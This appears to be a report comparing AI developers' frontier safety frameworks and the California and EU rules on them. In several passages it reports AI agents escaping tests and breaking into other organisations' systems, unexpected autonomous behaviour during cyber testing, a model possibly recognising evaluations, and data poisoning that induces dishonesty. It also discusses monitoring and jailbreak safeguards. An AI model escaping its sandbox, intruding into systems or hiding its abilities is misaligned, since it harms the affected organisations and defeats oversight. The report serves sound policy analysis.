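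Capability tests are meant to find out what a model can do, so a developer who decides whether to monitor a test by guessing its result may leave the most surprising models unwatched. OpenAI's August rule largely corrects this by requiring monitoring for every model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above, though staff still have to judge whether an untested model belongs in that group. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, so staff no longer had to make that judgment when a model had tools.

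Critics have also asked who was in charge. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that employees decided how to test a model whose abilities were unknown, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume. State attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about such decisions, and the group argues that the nonprofit that controls these decisions must answer for what happened. OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested models for biological and cyber dangers, in a reorganization before its planned stock market listing. Goryachev (2026), citing the Financial Times, writes that senior staff in several other teams took over the tests. This divided responsibility for the tests in the summer when they mattered most, though it need not have made them worse.

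OpenAI adopted most of its new rules after the break-in had exposed the gaps, so critics can fairly say that it acted under pressure. That doesn't make the rules worse, but there has been little time to test them. In November, OpenAI invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work on site and assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms, including those on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors inside the company could check whether the monitors run on every job they are supposed to cover, which is hard to tell from OpenAI's announcements.

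## Other designs at Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each begin with a dangerous ability and test how close a model is to having it. By contrast, Microsoft first screens its models for general ability, Meta works backwards from a catastrophe, and xAI has set limits on how often a model misbehaves. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts models from many developers into green, yellow and red zones.

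### Microsoft's screening tests

Microsoft builds and uses a wide range of models, many designed for speed and low cost, and testing whether each one can help with weapons would waste effort. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff begin with a "leading indicator assessment" of general abilities such as scientific and mathematical reasoning, planning, tool use and software engineering. Microsoft considers these precursors of dangerous abilities.

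Microsoft's assessment uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. This avoids the saturation that made some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology tests uninformative. But Microsoft will have to keep replacing benchmarks as models improve, which makes it harder to follow a trend over several years.

The assessment covers any model that falls under the main frontier AI laws. It also covers models Microsoft has fine-tuned, including other companies' models, if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Staff run the assessment during and after initial training, after post-training and before release, and at least every six months.

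A model that shows "frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment. Microsoft gives no score at which this happens. Testers fine-tune the model or give it tools, matching the resources of the attackers they have in mind, and rate it from low to critical for each danger. The levels for two of the dangers are:

| Rating | CBRN weapons | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives only public information, or does not answer | Does basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person under an hour |
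| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Does software tasks of a few hours but needs people to fix complex errors |
| High | Gives meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one | Does several days of general work, or nearly all coding at expert level |
| Critical | Makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person, or helps an expert with a highly dangerous new one | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

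Microsoft can release a model under its ordinary rules if the model is rated low or medium. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards until a new assessment rates the model medium or lower. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

Under Microsoft's framework, staff send executives a recommendation arguing that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can release the model securely. This is close to a short safety case, though the framework does not require one by name. Unlike OpenAI's new guidelines for training runs, it does not require anyone to write the opposing case.

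Screening makes sense if dangerous abilities rarely appear in models that are otherwise mediocre. It could miss a model trained heavily on biology that is unremarkable at everything else. Microsoft intends to move towards direct tests for dangerous abilities as those tests improve.

Another weakness is that the baseline can change. Microsoft may consider how much a model adds to the tools currently available, including models whose weights anyone can download. As those models improve, a new model that gives the same dangerous help adds less to the baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this in biology by comparing their models with the resources available in 2023 and 2021, respectively.

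The framework includes no example of a rated model, so it is hard to tell how much help Microsoft would consider "meaningful". Microsoft says it will publish each model's risk classification. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in February 2026 but has not yet defined rating levels for either.

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, April 2026) starts with the disasters the company wants to prevent. A disaster qualifies if there is a plausible route to it, its effects would be devastating, nobody could cause it in the same way without general-purpose AI, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Staff then describe threat scenarios that could lead to each disaster, identify the abilities each scenario needs and choose tests for them.

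One outcome on Meta's list is mass casualties or major financial loss from attacks on previously unknown flaws in popular software. In the matching scenario, AI finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find, and does so at much lower cost. Meta reasons that the list of outcomes will change more slowly than the abilities of any particular model. That is a good argument for starting with outcomes, although staff still have to update the scenarios and tests as models improve.

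In the previous version of its framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. This test was hard to meet, because a developer could argue that an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model or a determined expert. Meta now mainly asks whether the model could "substantially contribute", meaning that it would be a material factor. A model can therefore reach the high-risk threshold even if attackers have alternatives.

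Meta also softened its responses. The prescribed action for critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old policy stopped development at the critical level only if Meta could not mitigate the risk, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But the new policy requires security for critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not apply to high-risk models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new version as more rigorous. It is more rigorous about when Meta must act, but it is less clear that the actions it requires are more rigorous too.

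Meta's cyber tests have an unusually clear trigger for further testing. Meta gives a model simple hacking puzzles and up to ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and cannot deploy it until it has completed harder tests. A model with a 13% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve about 75% of the puzzles on average, so a model that fails most attempts can still reach the threshold. The harder tests include breaking into a network of several machines without setting off its standard defences.

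### The Muse Spark results

Meta rated its first Muse Spark model, from April 2026, high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same rating to a version that spends longer on a problem. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) kept that rating for the updated model and found that Meta could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk. Meta judged every risk to be "moderate or lower" with safeguards and released the model, including to outside developers.

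| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench), first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench), first attempt | 0.0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| Use of biological design tools | 39.2% | 55.2% | 67.4% |
| Google DeepMind's stealth challenges | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Google DeepMind's situational awareness tests | 29.3% | 55.1% | 60.0% |

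Muse Spark 1.1 solved nearly all the puzzles in one cyber test but almost none of the multi-stage attacks in the other. Gemini 3 Pro had shown the same pattern. The multi-stage attacks come from Irregular, a security company that described its work with Meta in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Meta interpreted the results cautiously but described them inconsistently in its report, writing in some places that it could not rule out the dangerous ability and in others that the model had demonstrated it.

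Meta publishes criteria for safeguards as well as for ability. Its example criteria for biology require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time when attackers use typical jailbreaks. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7% on the requests without jailbreaks. But a model could meet the second criterion while answering up to 60% of jailbroken requests unsafely, which is far too many for a model that Meta considers high-risk. Anthropic's classifiers blocked more than 98% of known attacks before the release of Claude Opus 4.

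The limits on misaligned behaviour are loose too. Under Meta's example, a model that is capable enough can misbehave in up to 50% of cases on a test of agents. Muse Spark 1.0 misbehaved in 47.7%. Version 1.1 did so in only 1.1%, but it also did much better on the situational awareness tests, so it may have recognized that it was being tested.

Meta judged the risk of losing control of Muse Spark 1.1 to be moderate or lower, even before safeguards. Four weeks later, Meta reported unexpected autonomous behaviour during cybersecurity testing, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rating may still be right, since a model can break out of a test without being able to cause a catastrophe.

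Meta plans safety cases only for loss of control, where a model would need further analysis if it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. For other dangers, staff assess the residual risk, and the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release the model. Meta then publishes the evidence in a preparedness report. The Muse Spark 1.1 report gives many test results but does not explain how a given refusal rate lowers the risk from high to moderate. Its ratings also do not cover Meta's strongest models, which the company announced in October in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026).

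### xAI's limits on behaviour

For a time, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had the simplest rules of any leading company. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

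Such limits let a developer test whether a model answers dangerous questions without first settling how much the answers would help an attacker, the question that took Anthropic so long with Claude Opus 4. They also set a definite pass mark, unlike OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Outsiders could repeat the test if they had access to the same questions.

But a refusal rate does not measure a model's ability. Suppose one model answers 4% of restricted questions with expert instructions, and another answers 8% with mistakes that would ruin any experiment. The first would pass and the second fail, although the first is more dangerous. The limit also gives no protection if a thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards.

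Even a success rate of 1 in 20 may be too high. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who needed 30 answers would get them in about 600 attempts. Account bans could stop a person long before that, but a program can send 600 requests quickly. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized an earlier version of the policy, which had the same limits, because xAI did not specify whether the rate included jailbreaks. The omission mattered because xAI had found strong biology and chemistry abilities in Grok 4, so safety depended on the safeguards.

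The limit on dishonesty was weak for a different reason. A model that lied in 45% of the tests would pass, however capable it was of causing harm. Meta also uses MASK, and its example threshold is even lower, at 40% honesty, but it applies the threshold once a model passes certain capability tests. Linking honesty requirements to capability is an improvement, because deception is more dangerous in a model that can work alone for hours.

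xAI's handling of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, showed how easily a company can set aside a numerical limit. It argued that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the policy made no exception for coding models. xAI also did not say whether the model had met the limit on restricted questions. A coding agent is an odd candidate for an exemption from a rule about loss of control, since it can run commands and change files.

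xAI's current framework, in effect since 30 June, contains neither number (xAI, 2026). xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and smaller ones when it updates a model, has a serious incident or finds that its reasons for accepting a risk have changed. Staff combine test results, red-teaming and estimates of likelihood and severity, then compare each risk with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin. This "risk acceptance determination" takes the place of a safety case, but xAI does not publish the criteria or say who applies them.

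The new approach can account for a model's ability, which the old limits could not, and it is better suited to cyber risk especially. In December, xAI relied on simple refusals to prevent cyber attacks because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. By June, it thought frontier models could already meaningfully help attackers plan attacks and develop exploits. xAI had said in December that it would add more numerical thresholds, but it removed the two it had while the danger was growing. Outsiders can no longer check a Grok model against a published limit. In July, xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

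### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory bases its system on the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability. Balanced progress would follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. For each danger, the laboratory sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line where the risk becomes intolerable.

A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where routine deployment and continued monitoring are enough. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The zone determines the response without requiring a written argument about the particular system.

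The laboratory judges risk by where a model is deployed, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. The same model could therefore pose different risks in a sealed test environment and as an agent with access to a company's network. This approach is more realistic than judging risk by ability alone, but it makes it harder to assign the model to a zone, because the developer may not know how customers will use it.

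In 2025, the laboratory tested recent frontier models from several developers and found none beyond a red line.

| Danger | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
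| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most |

Testing many developers' models in the same way makes the results easier to compare than each company's own ratings. It also shows how much a model's rating depends on where the thresholds are set. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but Google found later that year that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to Google's alert threshold for manipulation. Both findings could be right, because the two evaluations used different tests and different definitions of harm.

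The biology result is less definite than a colour suggests, because the laboratory thought it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper study before it could say more. Its yellow line worked as an early warning in that it showed where to look, but it left the same uncertainty that Anthropic and OpenAI faced that year. The green rating for cyber attacks also became outdated quickly, as OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

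The laboratory updated its tests in 2026 to cover agents that expand their own memory and tools, agents that take part in online communities, and attempts by models to copy themselves elsewhere. It found that contaminating 1–5% of a model's training data with false material could make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects. A green rating for deception may therefore no longer hold after further training. This is a particular problem for models with downloadable weights, since anyone can retrain them.

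The zones' main weakness is that the laboratory cannot enforce them on other companies. It can put a competitor's model in the yellow zone, but the competitor decides whether to restrict access or add safeguards. If most models stay in the yellow zone for years, the warning may also become less effective, as Google's cyber alert has.

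## What California and the European Union require

California and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into enforceable legal duties. In California, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, but largely decides what goes into it. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce severe risks, and most of them have agreed to give a regulator a written justification for each release.

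### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies with frontier models must report serious incidents but do not need a framework.

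A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

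- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The cyber part of the definition is narrower than most developers' own thresholds. A model that made human hackers far more productive could be rated High under OpenAI's rules without meeting it, because people would still be directing the attacks. On weapons, the law is stricter than some company policies. A developer can discount information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model, such as a competitor's.

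A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, chooses mitigations, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also describe how the company reviews the evidence before a release or extensive internal use, and how the company manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law sets no threshold, test or minimum standard for safeguards. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

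With each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

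A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Because the penalty is for breaking the framework's commitments, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by making fewer or weaker ones.

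New York has a similar law, and Illinois also requires independent verification of key disclosures, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* by Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules, but none has become law.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act calls the most advanced of these models "models with systemic risk". Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

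The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a developer can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

Signatories must always consider CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other systemic risks. For each of these four, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must describe the protections each tier calls for and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also explain why its criteria would keep the risk acceptable.

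When the developer applies those criteria, it must include a safety margin. Like a safety buffer, the margin allows for later gains in ability and for weak elicitation, but it must also allow for safeguards that users defeat. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. It suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been, so a developer whose earlier tests underestimated its models should leave more room.

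The developer runs light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it describes and justifies in its framework. It can base these points on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. Worrying results lead to deeper tests or a full assessment. The developer must also carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and again if something materially undermines the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

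If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not proceed with development, release or use until it has fixed the problem. Anthropic's current policy makes its promises to pause depend on what competitors do, but the Code contains no such condition. However, the strictness of the rule depends on the criteria for acceptable risk, which the developer writes.

### The Model Report and external evaluation

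A developer must normally give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report covers the risk estimates, the safeguards and their limits, and all relevant test results. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check what a score represents. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must provide an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

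Developers must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. They should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its chain of thought. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. METR had ten for its few tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

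A developer can skip outside testing for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The developer can also skip outside testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is practical while there are few qualified evaluators, but it means a shortage of them does not stop a release.

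### Whether either text requires a safety case

Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a safety case by name. SB 53 does not require an equivalent either, because a developer can comply by summarizing its assessments and results without arguing that the risk is acceptable. But a developer that promises a safety case in its published framework could violate SB 53 by failing to write one.

The Code requires something close to a safety case. In the Model Report, the developer must give a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. Those conditions resemble the defeaters that Goemans and colleagues list in their cyber template. The requirement is broader than Google DeepMind's because it also covers models below every CCL.

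The Code is less demanding about reasoning. It does not require a developer to explain how each claim depends on the evidence, or to appoint someone to argue the opposite side, as OpenAI now does for training runs. A long report could cover all the required headings and still have gaps of the kind Feakins and colleagues criticized.

### OpenAI's translation of its own rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code. OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, parts of which it restated in legal terms. Microsoft's policy has the same title as OpenAI's new framework but a different purpose.

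| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Biology and cyber levels | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, with very similar definitions |
| Loss of control | Tracks AI that improves itself | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
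| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Covered, but with no published tier definitions |
| Uncertainty in tests | Treats results as a lower bound | Also promises "appropriate safety margins" |

The law made OpenAI consider smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. It also led OpenAI to promise a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the conditions under which that justification might fail. The wording of this promise is almost the same as the Code's.

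In other places, OpenAI's document is looser than the Code. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may handle that risk better than testing beforehand. The fuller version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may include such tiers. OpenAI also says that it "may" seek outside input, whereas the Code normally requires external evaluation. OpenAI's examples of trigger points for lighter tests are the release of an updated model and a reason to think the risk has materially changed, neither of which would guarantee a test during a long training run.

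Having two frameworks also makes it less clear which promises California can enforce. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements, so it could argue that breaking a promise in it does not violate SB 53. OpenAI still must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had not yet split its rules in this way when it faced the first public accusation under SB 53. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and rated it High for cyber risk as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. Those safeguards are meant to stop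 a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It concluded from proxy tests and expert judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it had no definitive way to measure this.

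The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether there was an investigation.

OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a rule does little to constrain a company that wrote it and can interpret it at the moment of release. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court might have to decide what the framework's wording required. The same complaint would be harder to make under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. The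 Midas Project's founder thought the law set a low bar, requiring a company only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

### The Commission's first inquiries

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

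The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that by early September the Commission had asked some developers for information without naming them. In October it became known that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, after AI agents from both companies escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain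 under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The European Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

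An investigation would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code partly supports that view because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so the lawyers' objection still stands. If they are right, the EU's rules would not cover much of the danger during development that OpenAI's Critical threshold is meant to address.

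California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report its model's break-in at Hugging Face. A reportable incident generally involves either death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Under the EU Code, a developer must report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed an earlier bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required safety testing of some models before release.

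## How the developers' rules compare

California and the EU leave most of the detail to the developers, so the rules for a dangerous model still depend largely on which company built it. The latest published frameworks are Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Anthropic's version 3.4 and OpenAI's version 2, which OpenAI has promised to replace.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
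| What triggers testing? | The first external release, then any material gain in ability | A Risk Report every three to six months, or the release of a significantly more capable model | Any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and that existing safeguards do not cover |
| What result triggers action? | An alert threshold below the CCL | No set result; staff judge whether a model has crossed a threshold | An indicative threshold on an automated test, followed by a committee's judgement |
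| Must staff show danger or safety? | Danger at first, safety once a model reaches a CCL | Neither; they assess the risk and say whether the benefits justify it | Danger at first, safety once a model reaches High |
| When do biology protections fall due? | Security during development, the rest before external release | No deadline; ASL-3 protections stay in place | Security during development, the rest before external release; at Critical, all during development |
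| What written argument? | A safety case at a CCL | A Risk Report | A Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report at High |
| Who approves? | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and the Trust | The chief executive or a designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who reviews from outside? | Nobody, unless Google chooses | Independent reviewers in limited cases, and a yearly check of procedure | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
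| What must the company publish? | Nothing specific | The Risk Report, with redactions marked | Test results and reasons for major releases |

### When testing starts

Google and OpenAI test a model when they are about to release it or use it in a new way, while Anthropic tests for scheduled reports, which are due at most six months apart. With a schedule, testing doesn't depend on someone first noticing a jump in ability. But Anthropic has to include unreleased models only if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, so an internal model that was dangerous only in biology would not have to be included.

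OpenAI's rule covers more internal use. It applies to any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. It also applies when an unchanged model's circumstances change, for instance when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it or publishes its weights. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. Google can delay its full assessment until the first external release. Unlike the other three companies, Microsoft routinely screens models for general ability during their initial training.

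### What staff have to prove

Under Google's and OpenAI's rules, a model is acceptable until the evidence indicates that it has reached a threshold, after which the company must argue that its safeguards are good enough. Inconclusive results therefore favour release when the test is of capabilities and delay when it is of safeguards. Anthropic's version 2.2 required staff to show safety from the start. Version 3.4 requires them to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish what they find, but executives decide what to do if the evidence is unclear.

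The thresholds also differ, most clearly for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A company that had doubled its rate of progress would meet the main part of Anthropic's test and perhaps Google's, but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

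At these thresholds, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and Google needs a safety case. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning, but crossing it may require only an outside review of the company's report.

### When protections fall due

For biology, Google and OpenAI have nearly the same deadlines. For cyber attacks, OpenAI also requires protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a High model, but only if the model can work independently for long periods. Google requires deployment protections for its cyber CCL only before an external release.

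Google's rule looks too narrow after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Google has a separate threshold for stealth, which covers high-risk internal use. But a model can be good at hacking without being good at hiding from its overseers, so it may not reach the stealth threshold.

OpenAI's Critical level deals with this danger more directly, though OpenAI was slow to specify the level's requirements. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

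### Arguments, approval and review

Of the three developers, only Google's framework requires a document called a safety case, but readers outside the company may never see one. OpenAI now also wants a safety case before frontier training runs, and is still working on a framework that would formally require one. Anthropic's Risk Report is less formal than a safety case, but it is the only one of these documents that a company must publish at regular intervals.

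None of the three companies needs an outsider's agreement before a release. Google involves external experts "as needed". OpenAI promises outside tests only when it thinks a release warrants them and when they are "available and feasible". Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, so their criticism may arrive after the executives have decided, though Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the report goes to the board.

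METR's November review of Anthropic's section on automated research, which Anthropic's policy did not require, shows how an outside review can let readers know when they are missing something important. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Employees can provide another check. Anthropic must share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and it accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Google's framework gives staff no comparable right to see the evidence.

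### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in two months, and its staff already use the model to write code. In biology tests, the model comes close to giving novices serious help with a known weapon. Experts study the model for three weeks and still cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold.

**Google DeepMind** must complete its full assessment before the release. If the model has reached the alert threshold, staff must estimate how far it is from the CCL and draw up a response plan. They may reset the alert only if the model is still far from the CCL. In the meantime, staff may keep using the model without special approval. Google may also give it to a few trusted testers if its reviewers would accept the risk even if the model had reached the CCL.

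If Google decides that the model has reached the CCL, it needs a safety case before general release. Even to continue development, it needs security at level 2+ or another level it considers adequate. If the model has reached only the lower tier, Google needs approval but no safety case. Version 3.1 does not cover what happens if the experts remain unsure.

**Anthropic** must maintain its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that can significantly help novices. Version 3.4 does not specify whether this includes models that might have this ability, whereas version 2.2 was clear on this point. The gap may make little practical difference while Anthropic already has the protections in place. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does not have to publish anything about the biology risk while only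 its staff use the model.

Anthropic may pause whenever it chooses. Its promises to delay cover only models that cross the automated research threshold, so they do not apply here. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

**OpenAI** should have tested the model before staff began using it, if the model is an agent that substantially advances the frontier. Once the model seems likely to reach High, OpenAI must start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal rating. The advisory group may recommend treating the model as High, clear it, or ask for a deeper study. The framework mentions clearing only for models that score below the indicative thresholds, but it presents the group's options as examples, so the group could argue that it may also clear a model with higher scores.

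A High rating would require strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. Staff could continue to use the model. If it could also work alone for long periods, the framework's suggested response is a separate report on misalignment. OpenAI may rate the model High as a precaution, as it did with ChatGPT agent, but does not have to.

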